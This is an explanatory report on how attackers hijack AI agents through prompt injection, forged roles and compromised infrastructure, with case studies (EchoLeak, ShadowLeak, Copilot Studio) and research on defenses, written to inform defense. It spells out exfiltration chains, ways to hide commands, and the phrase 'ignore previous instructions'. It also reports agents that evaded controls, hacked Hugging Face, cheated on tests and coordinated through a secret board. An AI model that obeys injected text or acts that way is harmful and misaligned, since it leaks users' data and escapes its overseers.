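# How attackers control AI agents through injected instructions, manipulated permissions and compromised infrastructure

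## What an AI agent treats as an instruction

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, letting it read information, call tools and act for someone over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and handle mail. An agent receives its instructions in plain language, mixed with everything else it reads, including web pages, messages from strangers and records of its own earlier work. An outsider who can alter some of that material may be able to steer the agent, which then acts with the access its owner gave it.

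The best-known way to take control of an AI agent is prompt injection, in which text from a less trusted source gains the authority of a more trusted one. Other attacks target the agent's stored notes, its permissions, or the software between the user and the model. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts possible attackers into five classes: outsiders with no special access, people who control content the agent may read, people who tamper with its software components, insiders, and people who have taken over a service the agent relies on. Their success depends on how the agent gets its instructions.

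### One turn of the loop

Suppose the owner of a small firm uses an agent as a bookkeeping assistant, which a software company built and sells to the firm. The assistant reads the firm's mail and shared files, sends messages, and drafts payments, which the owner releases herself. One Friday she types one sentence asking it to process this week's invoices.

Before the model receives her sentence, the harness (the ordinary software around the model) combines it with other text to form the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the context for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user's message comes after the general instructions for the model, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions that the harness gathers from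 several places, and a description of the working folder. The bookkeeping assistant's context would look much the same, with the software company's system prompt (its standing instructions) at the top, some notes from earlier sessions, and the owner's sentence at the end.

The model uses this text to produce either a final reply or a request to call a tool. Here it requests a search of the mailbox for invoices that arrived since Monday. The request is only text in a format that the harness can parse, and the search has not run yet. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application determines whether to execute the call. If the harness runs the search, it adds the result to the context and sends the full text back to the model. The model then requests an attachment, then the shared file of suppliers, then a draft payment.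 A single turn can contain hundreds of such calls, and it ends when the model produces a message to the owner instead of another call.

Costa and colleagues write the loop with two functions, which in slightly simplified notation are:

M(h, T) → a tool call f(args), or a final reply

f(d, args) → (d′, res)

The model M takes the message history h and the set of tools T. A tool f takes the current state of the outside world d (mailboxes, files, the bank's list of pending payments) and the arguments the model chose, and returns a changed state d′ and a piece of text, res. Only the tool changes anything outside the conversation. The model produces its next call from a history that now includes res, so a supplier who writes part of res has written part of the input to the assistant's next decision.

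That text also stays in the model's context. Bolin explains that Codex normally begins each new context with an exact copy of the old one because this reduces computation. A sentence from the first email is therefore still there when the model drafts the last payment, and the harness keeps it there for the owner's next request. Once the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may or may not include a planted sentence.

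Two more components stand between the model's request and the bank. A connector is software that links the agent to a tool or service, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. An access token is a digital credential that lets whoever holds it use a service with stated rights. It is unrelated to the text tokens, or word fragments, that a model reads. The bookkeeping assistant would need access tokens for the mail account, the file store and the bank. Codex restricts what its own command-line tool can do, but it doesn't restrict tools connected through MCP, which have to enforce their own limits.

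### Principals and role markers

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products. In the bookkeeping case, the software company is the operator, the owner is the user, and the supplier who emails an invoice is not a principal. Anthropic wants Claude to treat a command inside an email, a document or a tool result as information, meaning that Claude should note the command and then decide what to do based on what its principals have asked.

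To apply a rule like that, the model needs to know where each piece of text came from. The harness, or the server behind it, joins all the messages into one string, and only role markers distinguish them. These are labels that identify the source of each stretch of text as the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. For example, according to OpenAI's guide to harmony, the message format of its open gpt-oss models, a reserved symbol opens each message, a short header names the role, a second symbol introduces the content and a third closes the message. For a tool result, the header gives the tool's name instead of "user" or "system". Developers train models to give some roles more weight than others when instructions conflict.

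The model does not choose the role labels on incoming text and cannot independently check them. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of intended model behaviour, states that the application always sets the role. Developers can submit messages labelled "assistant" that the model never produced. The "user" label is also used for any data that someone wants to put before the model, and Codex uses it for its description of the working folder. A label therefore records the role the harness assigned to a piece of text, which usually matches who wrote it.

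In OpenAI's scheme, tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates some to them. In one of the company's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on an internal wiki page, but an attacker has altered the page to include an order to switch off two-factor authentication. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask, even though the user delegated authority to the page.

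The bookkeeping assistant's whole job is delegation of this kind. An invoice is a request for money from someone who is not a principal, and the owner wants the assistant to act on it within limits she has never spelled out. She wants it to respect the amount and the due date, but not to obey a line at the bottom that asks for a copy of the firm's supplier list. A notice that the supplier has changed banks is harder to judge, because honest suppliers do send such notices. The distinction between information and command therefore still leaves the assistant a good deal to judge. Both companies also concede that their models do not always behave as these documents intend.

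### What "believing" an instruction means here

In this report, an agent "believes" that a principal, such as its owner, has instructed it when it behaves as it would if the principal had done so. The word is a convenient way to describe agents under attack and implies nothing about their inner experience.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, give a formula that makes the idea precise. They divide the context into the instruction I and the agent data, which has a trusted part D_T (what the tools themselves generate, such as the sender's address in a mail record) and an untrusted part D_U (what outsiders write, such as the body of the email). The attacker adds some text D_A to the untrusted part. An injected command succeeds when

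LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

where ‖ means that one text sits inside the other and ≈ means that the model gives almost the same output. On the left is what the attacker actually did. On the right is what would have happened if the same words had stood in the instruction.

The assistant believes the planted line about the supplier list, in the working sense, if it sends the list off just as it would have done had the owner typed the line herself. If it mentions the odd request to her and carries on with the invoices, it does not believe the line. This comparison is uninformative when the planted line asks for something the assistant would do anyway, such as paying the invoice on which the line appears, so a tester also needs a run with the line removed. Because a model samples its output, the same context can lead to different behaviour on different runs, so in practice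 belief in this sense is a matter of how often the assistant acts as if the owner had typed the line.

An agent might mistake an injected line for its owner's request and still decline it, as it would if the owner had asked, so the mistake does not always lead to harm. An agent can also identify its instructions correctly but rely on a forged record of who sent a message. It then does the owner's task with the attacker's data.

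### What the belief rests on

An agent's view of what its principals want rests on five things, and an attacker can alter each of them.

- The text. Anyone who can email the firm can put words into the assistant's context. Dehghantanha observes that such an attacker need not be a user of the agent at all, since the user may fetch the malicious content without knowing it.
- The labelled source of the text. This includes the role markers and also the smaller labels inside the data. The mail service fills in the sender's address and the sender writes the body, but the model receives both in the same block of characters.
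- Stored memory. If the assistant noted in March that a supplier had moved to another bank, it may pay the new account in April without looking at the original message again. A false note would work just as well as a true one.
- The permissions in force. In Codex these exist twice over, once as limits that software enforces and once as a paragraph telling the model what it may do and when it must ask. An attacker can go after the real rights, for instance by stealing an access token, or can mislead the model or the owner about what those rights are.
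- The software that delivers all of this. A tampered harness or connector could rewrite the owner's sentence before the model receives it, or the model's request before it reaches the bank. Some of these parts can change without anyone touching the model: the user's settings determine which server Codex sends its context to, and an MCP server can change the list of tools it offers in the middle of a conversation.

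Research covers some of the five items more than others. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages, system messages and tool descriptions are all trustworthy, and that the adversary can tamper only with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. Choi and colleagues likewise assume that agents, tools and services are honest, though the services may host content from dishonest people. Both sets of results therefore apply to the first two items but don't address the integrity of the software. Dehghantanha's survey of other people's findings covers more, including writable memory, access tokens with overly broad rights and compromised plug-ins.

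### Where the subject ends

Agents can do harm in many ways, but this report covers only cases in which an outsider gains a principal's authority, either over the agent or through it. Four borderline cases help define that scope.

If a supplier hides a command to the assistant in an invoice, that command is clearly an injected instruction. The same is true if the hidden command arrives in the user's own message. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity tips that ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The harness correctly labels the message "user" because the user sent it, but the user did not write the request and may not have read it.

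If an agent's owner talks the model out of its safety rules, say to get help with forging a tax document, that is a jailbreak rather than prompt injection, because the agent is not mistaken about who is speaking. Usage varies. Dehghantanha counts jailbreaks as direct prompt injection, but OpenAI separates the two, as this report does, and distinguishes third parties who mislead the model from users or developers who make harmful requests. A customer who tells a car dealer's sales assistant to ignore its previous instructions and sell him a car for a dollar is a less clear case. He is a principal, though one with less authority than the dealer. If his words override the dealer's terms, the agent has treated them as having an authority he lacks, so this is direct prompt injection.

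A criminal who sets up his own agent and openly tells it to send fake invoices is misusing it, but the agent has correctly understood its principal. This report does not cover that misuse, but it does cover the attack on a bookkeeping assistant that obeys a hidden command in one of the invoices.

The last case has no attacker. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as "dangerous actions that no human directed" and traces them largely to agents trying to cheat on their tests. An agent that exceeds its task in this way is a different safety problem from one controlled by an attacker, though the two are not entirely separate. The agents coordinated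 through a secret message board, which was the focus of independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI found that the agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them there.

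## How prompt injection turns content into commands

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect, depending on how the attacker's text reaches the model. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the agent. In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers at the security company Tenable got a travel-booking agent to reveal credit card details and book a trip for $0 this way. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the text somewhere else, such as in an email or on a web page, and the agent fetches it later while working on somebody else's request. The bookkeeping assistant takes requests only from the owner, so a dishonest supplier would have to use indirect injection.

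### How the attack got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, an early experimenter with the language model GPT-3, posted a prompt that asked the model to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore those directions and output a taunt. GPT-3 produced the taunt, even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. A day later the software developer Simon Willison gave the attack its name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He was worried about products built on GPT-3, because their developers joined their own instructions and the user's text into a single string, which left the products open to the same trick. Within days, Twitter users got a recruitment startup's bot, which replied to posts about remote work, to publish its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

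In these early cases the attacker was also the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the user is the victim, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page the user had open in the browser. They put instructions in a part of a web page that browsers don't display, then opened the page and chatted as an ordinary visitor would. Bing Chat normally ended a conversation when a user typed in a jailbreak, but it followed jailbreaks that came from the page. In most tests, the model kept following the injected instructions for the rest of the conversation.

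One of these hidden texts instructed the model to find out the user's real name and to be persuasive without raising suspicion. In a session where a researcher posed as a journalist, Bing Chat asked about his work and whether he wrote under his own name, then offered him a link whose address contained the name in scrambled form. The model devised this approach itself, since the attacker had specified only the goal. For attacks that needed more tools, Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on GPT-4, in which an incoming email made the model forward the same malicious text to contacts in the user's address book. They had less success with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, because instructions planted in a software package lost much of their effect inside larger programs. These demonstrations, several of them on prepared targets, showed that the attack was possible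 but not how often it would work.

### The invoice in symbols

Take the earlier invoice with a line at the bottom asking for the firm's supplier list. The formula that Choi and colleagues give for a successful instruction injection was

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

and each symbol now has a concrete meaning:

| Symbol | In the bookkeeping case | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
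| I | The system prompt and the request to process this week's invoices | The software company and the owner |
| D_T | The message's identifier, the sender's address, and field names such as "subject" | The mail service |
| D_U | The subject line, the message and the ordinary contents of the invoice | The supplier |
| D_A | The line about the supplier list | The supplier, as attacker |
| LLM(...) | The next tool call or the final reply | The model |

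Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot edit the system prompt or the user's request, so the supplier can only produce the left-hand side. The right-hand side, where the owner typed the line herself, still contains her real request, since D_A is added to I without replacing it. An assistant that sends off the list and then drafts every payment correctly therefore satisfies the formula, and the owner may notice nothing wrong. The formula also fits Goodside's example, with the order to translate as I and the sentence to translate as D_U, although the attacker there was the user. It doesn't cover forged facts, such as a false sender's address. For those, Choi and colleagues write a second formula that moves D_A into D_T.

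### Why a database can keep the two apart

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is a language that programs use to query a database. Suppose the firm's website has a search box for suppliers, and the program behind it builds each query by pasting the visitor's text between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the supplier's name ends early, and the database may run the rest of the text as a command, perhaps one that deletes a table. The program has joined trusted instructions and a stranger's text into one string, as with GPT-3.

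Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor types only as a name to look up. This works because a database handles instructions and data in inherently different ways, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs without his surname. He wrote it to warn security professionals against assuming that the two attacks are alike. A language model, by contrast, has no separate place for data. It reads one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, and nothing forces it to follow the role markers, which are tokens in the same sequence.

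Willison initially hoped for something like a parameterised query for models, with the instruction in one input and the untrusted text in another. One version of GPT-3 already had two such inputs, but it still followed commands placed in the second. Goodside proposed putting the untrusted sentence in quotation marks within a fixed format, and another programmer soon got around that. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he considered parameterised prompts extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models then available.

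Escaping, an older defense that marks special characters so that a database treats them as plain text, doesn't work well against prompt injection either. Choi and colleagues point out that SQL injection succeeds only if the attacker's punctuation exactly matches the syntax the database requires, while a model may accept a rough imitation, even an escaped one. An injected command can also be an ordinary English sentence with no special punctuation, so David C advises against relying on filters for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which attackers can reword endlessly.

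Another difference is that a database can store a supplier's name without acting on it, while the assistant has to act on parts of an invoice to pay it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, and recommends designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will get through.

### EchoLeak, from email to leaked data

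EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. The attacker needed no account at the target company and only had to send an employee an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct what happened next:

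1. The email arrived looking like normal business correspondence. Its instructions read as though they were meant for the employee, and Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts did not flag them.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, so the attacker's words and the company's secrets now sat in the same context.
3. The model followed the email. Copilot could not send messages by itself, so the instructions had it write an answer containing an image whose web address included the secret data. They also told it not to mention the email.
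4. A filter on Copilot's answers removed ordinary outside links, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
5. The employee's program tried to load the image as soon as it displayed the answer. It would load images only from approved addresses, so the attacker's link went through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch outside pages on request.
6. That request delivered the data to the attacker's server. The employee saw what looked like a broken image.

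The model's mistake comes in step 3. The later steps exploited more conventional weaknesses, and a stricter link filter or a shorter list of approved addresses would have stopped this version of the attack even after the model had obeyed the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. Reddy and Gujral also mention later changes that strip such links and images from incoming mail, and reported options to keep outside mail away from Copilot in some situations. Keeping outside mail away addresses the cause more directly, but Copilot can then no longer use what outsiders have written.

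Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers, so EchoLeak is evidence of what an attacker could have done to a widely used product. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to extract data from a production system. That claim is debatable, because Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products. Those earlier attacks usually needed the victim to click a link, whereas EchoLeak only needed the employee to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email.

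A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Visually hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the leak might leave no trace in the user's browser or on the employer's monitored computers because OpenAI's servers made the request. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

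### A patch in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no code. In November 2025, Capsule Security reported that a stranger could take over one of these agents by filling in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* describes how the text in one field overrode the agent's system instructions, and the agent sent data out through a connected email tool. Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2026-21520, on 15 January 2026.

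Microsoft classifies the flaw as command injection in its public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026). The category's full name refers to improper neutralisation of "special elements", which suits SQL, where a stray quotation mark is the special element. But a form field that contains a plausible English request may have nothing to neutralise. A patch can stop one form from passing its text to the model in a particular way, or stop one tool from sending the result. The agent still has to read what strangers write in forms, and the model still receives their words in the same stream as its instructions.

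Whether the patch fully closed even this path is disputed. Claw Times, a news aggregator, reported in April 2026 that data could still leak afterwards, but this has not been firmly confirmed. The claim may stem from the original demonstration, in which security controls detected the leak but did not block it, according to Adversa AI. Capsule had found a similar problem in forms for Agentforce, a rival product from Salesforce. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human confirmation by default when agents take actions by email. The confirmation requirement should also help against new kinds of injected text, provided the person confirming can tell that something is wrong.

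Researchers have kept finding new ways to attack Microsoft's assistants. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's search function. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it could extract emails and security codes after one click on a malicious link. The link contained the injected instructions but pointed to a genuine Microsoft address, as eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes, so victims had little reason to distrust it and web filters were unlikely to block it. Microsoft patched SearchLeak, and in August 2026 it patched another flaw Varonis had found, which was also exploited through a crafted link. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists this later flaw among AI incidents and hazards.

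### Where injected text gets in

A 2026 taxonomy from Google DeepMind, *AI Agent Traps* by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts hostile content by the part of an agent's operation that it targets:

| Class | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands in a web page that software reads but people don't see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Loaded wording that slants a summary |
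| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in a document store |
| Behavioural control | Action | A command to send private data to the attacker |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A signal that sends them all after the same scarce resource |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person overseeing the agent | Harmful steps that the agent passes on as advice |

The classes overlap. A hidden request for the supplier list in an invoice is content injection because of how it reaches the agent, and also behavioural control because of what it tells the agent to do. Semantic manipulation doesn't require a command, so it can fall outside prompt injection. For example, a supplier that calls its product "the industry-standard solution" is using a listed technique, but this is also ordinary advertising. The evidence for the classes is also uneven. The Decoder reports that Matija Franklin said every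 type has a documented proof of concept, but the paper describes the last two classes as more theoretical.

Web pages offer the most ways to hide a command. An attacker can put one in a comment in the page's code, in a label meant for screen readers, or in text positioned outside the visible area. Franklin and colleagues cite a test on 280 pages in which instructions hidden in the code changed AI models' summaries in 15 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A website can also detect that its visitor is an agent and serve it a different page, so the agent's owner could open the same address and find nothing wrong.

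An attacker can email instructions to a chosen recipient instead of waiting for the agent to visit a web page. Greshake and colleagues call this active delivery. Calendar invitations work in much the same way if the calendar accepts them from strangers. The description can hold any text, and the agent may read it when the owner asks about her week. Franklin and colleagues point to existing benchmarks that plant malicious prompts in calendar, mail and file-storage tools.

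Coding agents read issues, the public reports in which users describe bugs or ask for changes to a program. Choi and colleagues include comments on these issues among the content an attacker can write. Requests for action are normal there, so it is harder to tell an honest bug report from an attempt to command the agent. The package documentation that Greshake and colleagues tampered with poses a similar problem, because it is meant to give programmers instructions.

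Images can carry commands as readable text or as changes to the pixels that people barely notice. In one experiment that Franklin and colleagues describe, a user asked a harmless question about an altered picture and the model followed the instruction concealed in it. Documents can hide commands more crudely, in white or tiny text. Such text in scientific papers can lead AI reviewers to recommend acceptance more often, and it survives conversion to PDF, the format many suppliers use for invoices. A supplier might not even need to hide the command, because the owner delegated the invoices to the assistant so that she wouldn't have to read them.

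## Why models mistake who is speaking

Role markers label each part of the context, but a model has to learn in training how much weight to give each label. Researchers have measured how reliably models learn this, first from the models' behaviour and more recently from their internal workings.

### Ranking the sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that models often gave text from strangers the same priority as the developer's system prompt. The researchers, all at OpenAI, compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full control of the machine. They proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier output, and finally tool results.

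A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. A car dealer's AI sales assistant should comply if a customer asks it to speak Spanish, but if he tells it to sell him a car for a dollar, it should ignore that instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

Wallace and colleagues generated training examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. To get realistic attacks, they used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach a second model to plant misleading instructions in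 search results. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting. This rule is simple to train but doesn't suit an assistant that processes invoices.

They tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo against a version trained without these examples. Robustness improved by up to 63 per cent on their main tests and by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack they had left out of the training data. Stating the ranking in the system prompt without the training worked much less well. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the researchers considered it "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks". *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini.

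*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary training data also teaches models to trust the system prompt label, even when nobody intends it to, because models almost always obey the system prompt in the conversation logs used for training. If the harness mistakenly puts an attacker's text under a privileged label, the model is therefore more likely to obey it.

### How well the ranking holds

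Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether models follow the system prompt over the user when the two conflict. They took 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added pairs of contradictory formatting rules. The system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. They used six types of conflict and tested each twice, swapping which rule came from the system prompt and which from the user, which gave 1,200 cases that a program could score.

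The six models tested followed the rules 74.8 to 90.8 per cent of the time when given one rule at a time. When the rules conflicted, the models' average rates of obeying the system's rule ranged from only 9.6 to 45.8 per cent. Adding that the model must always follow the system's rule raised GPT-4o's rate to 63.8 per cent on the simpler prompts. Larger models did not reliably do better, as GPT-4o had a lower average than GPT-4o mini. The smaller model's average of 45.8 per cent was the highest of the six, which may reflect its training on the hierarchy.

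The models also rarely pointed out the contradiction. Llama-70B did so most often, in about a fifth of cases in one set-up, but even then it followed the system's rule less than a third of the time.

The experiment tested conflicting instructions about format, on models that are now old, with no attacker and no tool results. A user who got the short blog post she asked for was not harmed. The results are better evidence that role markers had a weak effect on behaviour than that any particular attack would work. They also don't show why the models failed. A model might represent a rule as coming from the system and follow the user anyway, or it might not represent the difference between system and user instructions.

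### Reading roles inside the model

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from those numbers, in this case the role.

Ordinary conversations are poor material for training such a probe, because text under a user marker usually also sounds like a user. The probe might learn the writing style and ignore the marker. Ye and colleagues instead took passages of web text and placed each one under five different markers: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning, and its reply. The passages were identical, so only the effect of the markers could tell the five versions apart. For a token t with hidden state h_t, the probe then gives a probability for each role, such as

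Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

with matching scores, such as Toolness, for the others.

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning scored 85 per cent on the reasoning scale, while the user's text and the replies scored 3 and 5 per cent. When they removed all the markers, the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. When they put the whole conversation under user markers, the reasoning scored 85 per cent again, and only 2 per cent on Userness. The probes had learned from markers alone, yet they responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as much the same thing, and relies on style when they conflict.

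For agents, the important case is user-style text inside a tool result. The researchers sampled 200 real conversations and ran them through four open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they moved the user's words under a tool marker, the words' Userness stayed between 76 and 88 per cent, whereas it should have fallen to about zero if the markers determined the role. Toolness never rose above 20 per cent. Style outweighed the markers from the models' early layers through to the later ones.

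The next experiment tested whether this predicts successful attacks. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a private file. The researchers wrote 212 different framings for the command. Some explicitly attributed it to the user, while others imitated the message formats of other models. The researchers measured the Userness of the command alone, excluding the framing. Only 24 per cent of the framings attributed the command to the user, but these made up the entire top 5 per cent by Userness.

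Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2 per cent of the time in the lowest Userness band and 70 per cent in the highest. Userness still predicted success among framings that made the same claim about who was speaking. In related experiments, models also trusted outside text too much when it resembled their own reasoning, and trusted it much less when the researchers rewrote it in another style.

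Models can also confuse roles when no attacker is involved. Ye and colleagues found that the later text appeared in the context, the lower it scored as system text, and that inserting system markers made no difference. This may explain an earlier finding that system prompts lose priority as they get longer.

The study's probes covered only four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger models might separate roles better. The probes are also linear, meaning they detect each role as a straight direction in the hidden states, so they could miss a role that a model stores in another form. Ye and colleagues respond that the scores predict which attacks succeed, which would be surprising if they measured something irrelevant. But a framing that raises Userness might also make the command more persuasive in other ways. The experiment on reasoning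 style gives stronger evidence of cause, because the researchers changed the style while keeping the argument the same. The 70 per cent figure comes from framings designed to vary widely, so it doesn't estimate how often real web pages hijack agents.

### Recognising the role or recognising the attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons an agent may ignore a hidden command. In role perception, the model identifies the text as a tool result and so does not obey it. In attack memorisation, the model ignores the text because it resembles an attack from training. Role perception should work however an attack is worded, while memorisation fails once the attacker finds wording different enough from the training examples.

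They argue that current models rely on memorisation. In one of their tests, all but one of the models followed a plain injected command in at most 2 per cent of attempts. But style easily overrides the role markers, so this low rate is not good evidence that the models perceive roles well. Memorisation would also explain why human testers can often break models that score almost perfectly on standard tests.

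An assistant asked to process invoices could also refuse to send out the supplier list because doing so has nothing to do with invoices, without working out who wrote the request or recognising a known attack. Ye and colleagues would probably consider this a poor substitute for knowing who is speaking. They warn that a model that can't tell its user from a web page has to treat similar requests from both with suspicion, so it may also refuse its owner when she really wants to send the list. This check also helps little when the attacker's request fits the task, as a change of bank details does.

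### Retraining and redesigning the model

StruQ, which came out two months before the instruction hierarchy, was designed to separate commands from data for models, as parameterised queries do for databases. Chen and colleagues trace the problem back to early payphones, which signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a tone down the same line as the voice. One caller got free calls by making that tone with a toy whistle from a cereal box. Phone companies eventually fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

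With StruQ, the developer submits the instruction and the data separately. A program joins them with reserved separator symbols and removes anything in the data that could be mistaken for one. Chen and colleagues train the model on examples where the data contains extra instructions and the correct answer doesn't follow them. They think standard training is partly to blame for prompt injection because it teaches models to follow instructions anywhere in the input.

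The filter is ordinary software, so it can reliably stop an attacker from using the exact separators, but the model still has to learn to ignore the rest of the attacker's text. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, every attack written by hand succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. The success rate of TAP, an automated method in which another language model keeps rewriting the attack, fell from 97 to 9 per cent on Llama. The rate for a method that uses the model's own internal calculations to choose the attack text fell only from 97 to 58 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe StruQ as "not yet fully secure".

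SecAlign, a later defence, uses preference optimisation to train a model on pairs of answers, favouring the one that follows the user over the one that follows the injection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related model, Meta-SecAlign, built on the small Llama-8B. The average success rate of attacks with fixed wording fell from 13.48 to 0.81 per cent. Against an attacker that kept revising its text, the number of hijacked tasks fell only from seven to five out of 40. With no attack present, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from about 40 to 30 per cent. *PIPETTE* promotes a rival method, but the gap it found between fixed and revised attacks fits what Chen and colleagues found with StruQ.

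*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises the model more for serious violations. For example, letting a tool result override a platform's safety rules is treated as worse than mishandling a conflict between two low levels. This could help developers who need finer distinctions than system, user and tool. However, the model still has to learn which level a passage belongs to, the step where Ye and colleagues found the weakness.

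Role embeddings target that weakness more directly. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the model. Normally a marker appears only at the start of a message, and the model has to keep track of the role through the text that follows. With role embeddings, the software would build the role into the numbers for every token, so each word of an invoice would be marked as tool text. An attacker who controls only the words can't change that signal. Wallace and colleagues listed the idea as future work in 2024, and several groups have since developed versions of it.

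Even with a permanent signal, the rest of the network could still learn to rely on style, as the models that Ye and colleagues tested did despite the markers. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it more attack patterns. A probe might also help detect attacks, since the harness has a record of which text came from a tool and could flag any of it that the model represents as coming from the user.

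### When more training attacks don't help

Developers often prepare an agent by running an automated attack tool against it, saving the attacks that work, and training the agent on them. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that a tool that finds more working attacks doesn't always produce a safer agent.

They compared two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each of which trains a language model to write injections. On 560 practice tasks with the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39 per cent and 4,282 attacks for RL-Hammer. The researchers trained separate copies of the agent on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate correct behaviour, and repeated the process with Llama-8B. They then tested every copy on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. For each copy, the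 table shows how many tasks the most successful attack hijacked, converted from the researchers' percentages. The last column covers a third collection, which came from the researchers' own tool.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
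| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

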